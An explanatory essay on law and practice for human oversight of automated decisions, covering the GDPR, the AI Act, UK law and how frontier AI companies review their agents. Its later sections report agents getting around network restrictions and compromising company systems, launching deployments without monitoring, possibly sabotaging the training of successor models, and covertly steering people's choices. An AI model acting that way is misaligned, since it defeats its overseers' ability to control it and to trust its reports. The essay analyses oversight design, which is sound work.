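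The usage data most strongly support asking users for fewer but more important approvals. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests for individual permissions but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. The two figures measure different things, since a user may reject a harmless plan because another approach seems better. But users can judge a plan against what they wanted, while judging a single command takes technical knowledge and attention to detail.

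A filter can also make each remaining request more worthy of attention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. A person who has to approve every action and performs like Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than one of the five. Suppose instead that a filter sends the person 89 percent of the dangerous actions and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The person would see about 24 requests, and nearly one in five would be dangerous, instead of one in 200. The person would need to refuse only about 15 percent of the dangerous requests to stop as many as without the filter. But about one dangerous action in nine would go ahead without anyone seeing it first.

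Fewer prompts alone would not be enough, because the testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If users approve only the plan, the agent may depart from it afterward, so something else, such as a classifier, still needs to check the individual steps.

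## How laws assign the two roles

Laws differ in the role they give people in automated systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions made by a computer alone, which gives organisations a reason to give a person some part in each decision. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to have people who can monitor and stop them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for the driving while a car drives itself, and frees the person in the driving seat from blame for it.

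### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused benefit or loan would normally qualify. The article prohibits such decisions, with some exceptions. The National Law Review says these include consent and decisions that are necessary for a contract. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

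Under Article 22, if an official takes a real part before a decision takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If a computer decides alone under one of the exceptions, a reviewer may have to look at the case afterwards, but usually only if the claimant asks. The claimant's complaint makes an error easier to find than it would be in a stack of 400 files that all look sound.

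How much the official has to do is less clear, because "solely" could mean that any human contribution is enough. The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. They expect the human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### When producing a score is deciding

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved, which calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's information. OQ asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. The agency explained its method in outline but withheld the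 details as a trade secret.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing because it only supplied a number and the bank chose what to do with it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

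Part of the Court's reasoning was about who could explain the refusal. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could have asked it for the logic behind that decision, but the bank generally didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score. SCHUFA did know, but would not have owed OQ an explanation. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the ruling, the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency and not just on the lender.

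The bank's loan officer was in much the same position as Ruth, who could refuse to sign but couldn't interpret the score. After SCHUFA, a process can still fall under Article 22 even if someone like Ruth is added at the end.

"Draws strongly" is hard to measure, though. In version B of the benefits office, a perfect officer would approve 98 percent of decisions and one who rubber-stamped everything would approve 100 percent. To tell them apart, a court would need to know how long the officer spent on each file, what they could see, and whether they ever caught a known error. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to an office that both runs the system and employs the officer, because such an office cannot blame another organisation for its own lack of an explanation.

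Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed reform of the GDPR would no longer treat the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article remains the law in the meantime.

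### People who can stop the system

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as assessing whether people qualify for public benefits or are creditworthy. Others are high-risk because they are, or help keep safe, a product such as a lift or medical device that is regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the provider's main duty on oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

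- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

These are mostly abilities that a monitor needs, but the article also covers systems that advise a human decision-maker, and an approver would also need to interpret and reject outputs.

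Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification systems and requires approvers. When such a system matches someone's face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have each verified it. Baum and Laux interpret oversight under Article 14 as corrective, but here it is a precondition for acting. EU or national law may waive the double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

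The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system until the risk is dealt with. It must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help a forum establish who did what.

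The officer owes none of these duties personally. If the benefits office gives its officer a stop button but no time to read the files, the office is at fault under Article 26 and must answer to the regulator. This partly protects the officer from becoming a moral crumple zone, although an employer or a newspaper can still blame the officer.

Neither article limits how many decisions one person can oversee. Article 14 requires measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An office could argue that one officer for 400 claims is enough, and a regulator would have to decide what "effectively" means.

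### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

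If a system is already on the market or in use on the relevant date, the rules for high-risk systems apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender's system has no such deadline. A benefits system that enters service in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before the office had to give its officer the training and authority that Article 26 requires.

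The exemption also applies to a design rather than to each unit. Once a supplier has lawfully put one unit on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. Suppliers therefore have a reason not to change systems that would be expensive to adapt for human oversight.

The same regulation relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy" among the people who operate their systems, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The requirement that overseers be competent is separate, so an office could meet the general duty and still appoint an overseer who is not competent.

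### Does Article 14 protect people better than Article 22?

Baum and Laux argue that a well-implemented monitor under Article 14 of the EU AI Act may protect people better than the human involvement in decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. As worded, Article 22 requires only that a person be present, and someone can meet that requirement by clicking "approve" without thinking.

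The comparison is uneven because it sets a good monitor against a bad approver. An approver who reads 36 files a day and clicks through the rest catches as many errors as a monitor who reads the same 36, and a staff large enough to read every file before approving it would catch far more. The difference in protection comes from how much time, knowledge and authority the person has. Baum and Laux are right that the text of Article 14 addresses these more than the text of Article 22 does. The regulators' guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling have narrowed this gap, since under both, more matters than whether a person was formally present.

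Compliance with Article 14 could also become a formality, like the empty signature. In the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Laux imagines an organisation that gives its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to say it has instructed the overseer well. To learn whether the instructions worked, it would have to test the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive. Laux says that international standards on human oversight are not near completion. If the eventual standards treat such instructions as sufficient, Article 14 will protect people little better than an unthinking click. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is probably a weak point, because the students in Skitka's flight experiment followed most of the wrong instructions despite a warning.

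Article 22 of the GDPR and its safeguards often give a claimant the right to have a person reconsider the case, while Article 14 of the AI Act gives the claimant no right to make an overseer do anything. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them, but the deployer must provide it, and the overseer may never hear of the request.

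The two articles also cover different systems. Article 22 applies to any significant decision that a computer makes alone using personal data, even if the program just follows rules that an official wrote. Article 14 covers only high-risk AI. It might not cover the program that misreads payslips, even though that program's errors can decide a claim, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data.

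An office in the EU can't choose between Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place. Version A could have an excellent monitor and still break Article 22, since most letters go out without anyone reading them. The office would need to rely on one of the exceptions, most likely a national law that authorises the decisions. Baum and Laux's claim is plausible if it is about who will catch more of a system's errors, but it does not show that a monitor can replace the person whom a claimant is entitled to reach. Article 14 also gives claimants no protection until it applies.

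### What the European Data Protection Supervisor rejects

Both articles depend on what people can do in practice. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper lists twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic, but it offers no legal interpretation.

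Organisations assume that a system will stay within the conditions its designers planned for and will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. They also assume that the people involved know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions.

The other seven, which the EDPS groups under how people and technology interact, are closest to the two legal roles. The EDPS rejects the assumptions that:

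- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system;
- operators have the authority to decide;
- people and machines work better together;
- operators have suitable ways to override the system;
- transparency and explanations improve oversight;
- human oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

The claim about supervised systems is directly relevant to Article 22. The EDPS's example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by how likely they were to reoffend. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the deployer should presume that the system is acting on its own and oversee it accordingly. That resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA and has the same weakness, since frequent agreement alone is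 weak evidence that people are relying on the system.

More direct evidence comes from a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Earlier research had found less automation bias among specialists doing their own kind of work, but this result is a reason not to assume that expertise is enough to prevent it.

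In discussing authority, the EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The example is not an exact fit, because the group's members were advisers rather than operators, but it shows how an organisation can have experts looking at a system without giving any of them the power to correct it.

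The EDPS defines an operator as someone who is properly trained to supervise a system and has enough authority to override it. Many of the people organisations put in this job would not meet that definition, which seems to be the paper's main criticism.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

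The UK wording is stricter than the EU's because an unthinking signature fails the test on the text alone, without relying on guidelines or a court ruling. An officer in version B who clicks "approve" on every file after a glance would probably not be meaningfully involved. However, failing the test has less serious consequences in the UK. In the EU, a decision that fails is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, an organisation can generally make such a decision if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

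The UK therefore relies more on the person who reviews a decision afterwards. This is reasonable if errors are easy to reverse and people know they can object. It works less well for a claimant who doesn't realise the decision is wrong or who can't wait for the review.

UK law is stricter about sensitive information such as health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may use such data to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement only in limited circumstances, such as when the person concerned has given explicit consent, or when the law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest in it. Claims for disability benefits usually involve health data. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions, which might provide the legal authority, but the department would still need to show the public interest. It could avoid having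 to meet these conditions by giving officers enough time to be meaningfully involved.

### Moving responsibility along with control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible for the driving when a vehicle is driving itself, which is meant to keep drivers from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

The Act treats a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" only if equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needs someone to watch the road is therefore not self-driving in law, however rarely that person has to act. The Uber car in Tempe would have failed this test, and Rafaela Vasquez would have remained responsible for the driving. But a company could not have obtained authorisation for such a car as self-driving and then relied on its customers to do the monitoring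 that was her job.

A car that passes can have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control but isn't driving. While the self-driving feature is on, this person has immunity from offences arising from how the car drives, such as running a red light. Responsibility for the car's behaviour passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. The government can fine that company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information to the regulator. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault.

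The user-in-charge must still be licensed and fit to drive, because the car may signal them to take over. They are also responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance, the condition of the car and whether children are wearing seat belts.

The handover to a human driver is difficult. When the car needs one, it issues a "transition demand", a signal that must give the user enough time to prepare and take control. Once that time has passed, the user loses the immunity even if they have not taken the wheel. The car must also be able to respond safely if the user doesn't, for example by stopping. This is better than the one second that Uber's software set aside before braking. But experiments on takeover suggest that people can have their hands on the controls before they understand the situation. If the period is too short, the user could become legally responsible again before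 they are able to exercise control.

Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge. A licensed company must then oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Its remote staff may resemble Waymo's assistants, but the company answers to the regulator for how well it does the job.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but it is only partly in force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small trials of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The immunity covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. Drivers who use cruise control or lane-keeping in an ordinary car remain responsible for everything it does.

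### Three legal forms and nine reasons

The laws described so far give people different roles for different purposes. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) that research has obscured these differences by treating human oversight as a single general concept. Goldenfein distinguishes legal regimes that require a human as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". Each creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the automation.

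Article 22 seems to fit the final decision-maker, and Article 14 mostly fits the system operator. The term "supply chain input" is less familiar, and suggests a person whose checking an organisation obtains as part of a product or service. For example, the benefits office might buy its payslip data from a supplier whose contract workers correct doubtful readings before delivery. A human would have checked the payslip, but the benefits officer wouldn't know who it was and couldn't ask what they saw.

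Goldenfein thinks organisations use these forms to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. That would explain why oversight remains popular with lawmakers even though, according to Goldenfein, empirical studies consistently find that it does not improve performance. "Consistently" is too strong, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI. But an organisation can benefit from a person's signature even if it doesn't improve the decision.

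In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify nine roles that a human may usefully play in an automated system, and urge lawmakers to be clear about which ones they want. The table applies these roles to the benefits office, where one officer has time to read 36 files a day properly.

| Role of the human | Version A (monitor) | Version B (approver) |
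|---|---|---|
| Corrective: fix errors and bias | In the 36 files the officer reads | In the same 36, if the officer approves the rest unread |
| Resilience: act as a backup or stop the system in an emergency | Yes, if the officer notices the failure | Yes, since letters wait without approval |
| Justificatory: give reasons that make a decision legitimate | Not for unread files | Only for files the officer has judged |
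| Dignitary: treat the person affected with respect | Hardly, if nobody opens the file | Hardly, at 54 seconds a file |
| Accountability: be someone who can take liability or blame | For poor monitoring | For each approval |
| Stand-in: show that a human is there | Yes | Yes, with a signature as proof |
| Friction: slow the process down | No | Yes |
| "Warm body": preserve a human job | Yes | Yes |
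| Interface: help people deal with the system | Only if claimants can contact the officer | Only if claimants can contact the officer |

The easiest roles to fill are those that require only a person's presence. An employer can preserve a job and show that a human is there without giving the officer time to read anything. Correcting errors and giving reasons are harder, and a law that requires only "a human" does not ensure that either happens. The roles can also conflict, since slowing a decision down gives the officer a chance to think but makes the claimant wait.

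### Who answers to whom in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country and Articles 14 and 26 already apply to its system. The supplier answers to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act, for designing the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The office answers to the same regulator for giving the officer adequate training, authority and support, and for suspending the system if it becomes dangerous. The office also answers to the data protection authority for complying with Article 22, and to a tribunal if a claimant appeals. These duties are the same in versions A and B.

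In version A, the officer is a system operator and answers to the manager for the monitoring. The manager can fairly ask which files the officer read, what they noticed and whether they reported it. It would be unfair to ask the officer to justify a refusal that no one read before the office sent it. The office must defend that refusal and show that the law allowed the system to decide alone.

In version B, the officer is formally a final decision-maker. The manager can ask for the officer's reasons on any file, and the office may rely on those reasons before the tribunal. If the officer had only 54 seconds, the tribunal should be sceptical of the reasons, and the manager who set the workload has more to explain than the officer.

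If one of the supplier's contract workers is at fault, the chain of accountability is longer. The worker answers to the supplier, the supplier answers to the office under their contract, and the office answers to the claimant. The worker, the supplier and the office may each be able to explain only their own part. The claimant will not get a full explanation unless the contract entitles the office to find out who checked the payslip and what they changed.

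## How organisations can connect monitoring to accountable decisions

Laws that require human oversight usually assume that people can provide it. Green examined whether the evidence supports that assumption. The 41 policy documents he collected rely on people in three ways. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person may depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

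Green concludes that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An organisation can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research he reviews suggests that they don't. When police in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

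Green thinks oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and provides someone to blame when it fails. Detroit's police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks the chief and the companies behind the system bear more of the responsibility than the officers who used it.

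Green's evidence is a good reason for scepticism, but it doesn't show that people can never oversee algorithms effectively. He himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' mixed results also suggest that whether oversight works depends on the people, the system and the task, so an organisation has to test its own arrangement. Green would make this testing a condition of using the algorithm.

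### Approval before use

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, requires a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency first asks whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as many critics say of police facial recognition. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair. A well-tested algorithm could add up a claimant's wages with little human help. A person should decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, particularly if the algorithm is untested. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

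An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm must also show that they are able to do so. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick to run, and then with practitioners. The agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments must publish a report on any system they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval.

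An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight in high-risk uses and for excluding any system with biases that overseers could not prevent.

Good trials take a lot of work. If the benefits office believes an officer would cut its error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, it needs about 2,300 claims decided with the officer and 2,300 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Working out the right answer to every claim, at ten minutes each, would then take one person nearly 130 working days. A less thorough trial may mislead, because staff who know they are in a trial will probably pay more attention than they will a year later. A council can also approve a report that few of its members understood.

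Even an excellent trial tests a system only under the conditions at the time. If the trial ends in March and the council approves the system, a large payroll company could redesign its payslips in June, causing the program to count the employer's pension contribution as wages. The office would then refuse claimants it should have paid. Green also wants agencies to monitor a system after adopting it, for instance by tracking how staff override it. But staff who see only the program's figures would have no reason to override them. Approval in advance can settle whether to have a system and who answers for that choice, but somebody still needs to notice errors like this one while the system is running.

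### Separate people for cases and patterns

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight during operation into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or stop individual outputs. People in the systemic layer look for trends across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual obligations. Anyone who finds a problem they can't fix passes it to another layer.

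One of the framework's worked examples is air traffic control. Each controller guides the aircraft in one sector of airspace and hands them over to the controllers of neighbouring sectors. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and recommend new routes. The tools can create a new conflict while solving another, or lack information that the controller has. Controllers oversee the tools by deciding whether to accept or reject each recommendation. Their supervisors watch several sectors and can merge quiet ones or split busy ones. Both controllers and supervisors can override a recommendation or switch off a malfunctioning tool.

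Controllers can handle each case well and still miss a fault in the tool, such as a wrong wind estimate. Suppose one controller sees an aircraft arrive earlier than the tool predicted and reroutes another to make room, and a controller two sectors away does the same an hour later. Neither can tell that the two errors have the same cause. In the systemic layer, logs record the wind estimates, aircraft performance and route calculations behind each prediction, so specialists can compare the two reports, replay the incidents and find the fault. The controllers are too busy to do this themselves, but they are still needed to keep the aircraft apart because the specialists would be far too slow.

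An organisation has to pay for staff in each layer and for the time they spend reporting to one another. The arrangement fails when everyone assumes that someone else has dealt with a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for recording who does what, and its developers filled it in for four uses of AI. In the hiring example, filling it in exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other. The exercise suggests that the template can reveal gaps on paper, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

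People who handle individual cases also need a manageable job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on the AI's weaknesses and on borderline cases. The study used four small workshops to examine how people experienced the work, so it can't show which method catches the most errors.

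### Planning for overseers who fail

Adding layers of oversight does not help if the overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that some overseers will have these problems. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by planning for untrustworthy officials, with elections, courts and divided powers. Laux would require organisations to justify their overseers' role with evidence of competence, limit how long overseers serve, and have them share important decisions. No single body would have unlimited power, the process would be transparent, and people affected by a decision could challenge it.

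These safeguards can work against each other. An auditor who must leave after a few years has less reason to please the company, but a new auditor knows less about its systems. Sharing a decision adds to the wage bill and helps only if people judge independently. If two benefits officers each catch 40 percent of errors and read every file separately, together they catch 64 percent, but they also raise nearly twice as many groundless objections. If the second officer sees the first one's initials and trusts them, the office still catches only 40 percent. Laux adds that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements, and suggests a third.

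### Testing the whole chain with planted errors

An organisation can test whether its overseers notice errors by planting some. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are checking, and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

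Where the tester puts the error determines which parts of the process are tested. A wrong figure typed into the officer's summary tests only the officer, while a fake payslip in the new format, submitted with an ordinary claim, also tests the program that reads it and the filter that picks files for review. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of end-to-end test, which counts the flaws that get past both the machines and the people.

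The results need careful reading because they vary by chance. An officer who catches 40 percent of errors on average could easily catch anywhere from 10 to 22 of the 40 errors planted in a week, or 25 to 55 percent. A manager who disciplined the officer for catching only 12 would probably be punishing bad luck. Over four weeks and 160 planted errors, the likely range narrows to between 32 and 48 percent.

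Convincing fakes take time to prepare and to read. The method also tends to overstate how well overseers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, and because testers can plant only the faults they have thought of. In May, nobody at the benefits office would have thought to plant a pension contribution in the wrong box. A low score is therefore strong evidence that an office is unsafe, but a high score is only weak evidence of safety.

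### How AI companies review their own agents

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have the same problem on a much larger scale. AI agents now do much of the work of developing the next models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a company could hand this work to agents with goals it did not intend, and that those agents could sabotage the training or testing of their successors. To track how much of the work companies have handed over, the report distinguishes between carrying it out, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

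Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The company also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. An agent leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output.

AI systems also do most of the reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' disclosures that people review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 a week, or at most one in every million transcripts. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions went to further review.

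These figures cover dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who check the work they give to agents. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, according to a company study that the report quotes, so people are still involved. But an engineer who is checking whether code runs may not notice sabotage.

Scale is the strongest argument for automated monitors. Spending one minute on each transcript at Anthropic would take between 28,000 and 56,000 full-time staff, and reading 50 at random would be almost useless for finding rare problems. Monitors can also be fast. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. They may also be more reliable than people, at least for some dangers, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more planted commands than its paid testers did.

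But neither company describes its monitoring as complete. Anthropic's coverage figure applies to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors "most" of the settings in which it deploys frontier models. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it watches.

The companies know less about their human reviewers than about their monitoring systems. Apollo has tested the monitoring systems at both companies by planting failures in agents' transcripts, but neither company has published a comparable test of its reviewers. Anthropic says that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step or of the AI summaries that feed it. This gap is serious because people see only about one flag in 2,000, and an automated filter largely determines which flags they see. The case for governments requiring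 such tests doesn't depend on who runs them, though Apollo would probably gain work from a requirement.

A monitor can also catch a problem long before anyone stops it. In the OpenAI incident, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes after the monitor raised it, but OpenAI didn't end the agent's run for another two and a half hours. Because nearly all the delay came after the review began, a faster monitor would have made little difference. Giving the reviewer the authority to pause the run at once might have greatly shortened the delay.

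People still make the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues list the roles that hold this power, including chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy. The report's opening summary states that companies are increasingly handing such decisions to agents, but the evidence in the report does not fully support this. Its main example is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment while a person set the direction. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

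### Can a person answer for evidence that AI reviewed?

A chief scientist who approves a release may never see the raw evidence. AI agents help to build the tests, filter the results and summarise the findings. If the board later asks why the chief scientist thought the model was safe, an answer that cites only the summary would be accurate but would not adequately justify the approval.

Leaders rely on other people's work, and a minister remains accountable even for decisions based on files that only officials have read. But a forum can question an official who misled the minister, and the official could lose their career. Nobody can hold an AI monitor to account in that way. The person who chose the monitor, tested it and reported its weaknesses should therefore answer for it.

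With such a person in place, the chief scientist can fairly be held accountable for relying on the monitor. The chief scientist would need to know how often the monitor misses planted flaws and which systems it doesn't cover, and have the authority to send someone back to the original transcripts. Otherwise, the chief scientist is in the same position as Ruth, who signed decisions based on a score she couldn't interpret.

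Adding a human reviewer after the monitor does not necessarily help. Suppose the monitor and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of problems, independently of each other. If both examine everything, only 1 percent of problems escape both. If the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, 19 percent go unaddressed, because someone acts on a problem only when both have noticed it. The reviewer is still useful for dismissing false alarms. To find what the monitor missed, the organisation needs other ways to get evidence, such as staff who can report concerns directly or auditors who investigate without waiting for a flag.

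The agents may also influence the decision itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86 percent of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. The report proposes measuring the danger by giving senior staff deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. That could work for decisions managers make every day. But a company might release only a handful of major models a year, and it would need far more fake proposals than real ones to learn anything reliable about its chief executive. For rare decisions, a forum will learn more from the reasons the decision-maker gave at the time.

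### A record of who decided and who objected

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a record of every consequential decision about frontier AI. One of its examples is an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which agents under evaluation got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody worked out what response it called for, and OpenAI did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

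The proposed record has five entries:

- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
- who made the decision;
- whether anyone could still stop it and undo it;
- what happened afterwards.

A company starts a record of its decision before it acts. An independent supervisor reads the whole record, and the public gets a summary. Only the supervisor learns who objected, so that junior staff can object safely. The decision-maker must be an identifiable person with defined authority, not just a committee or a job title. If that person overrides a warning, the company names them in the record.

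The company should want more evidence before making a decision if the entry on undoing it shows that it would be hard to reverse. For example, the company can switch off an internal agent tomorrow, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When an AI has reviewed the evidence, the first entry could list the monitor, its latest miss rate and the person who tested it. The board would then have someone to question about each step.

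Writing the record takes time and gives critics and lawyers material to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company might add objections after the decision, when they can no longer change anything, or keep perfect records that never lead to a correction or a penalty. A forum that punishes every bad result would also encourage people to avoid hard cases, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing.

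This is accountability for the process, which improved people's judgement in simple tasks but not in more complex ones. Releasing a frontier model is a complex decision, so the record may do more to help a forum judge it than to help the company make it well.

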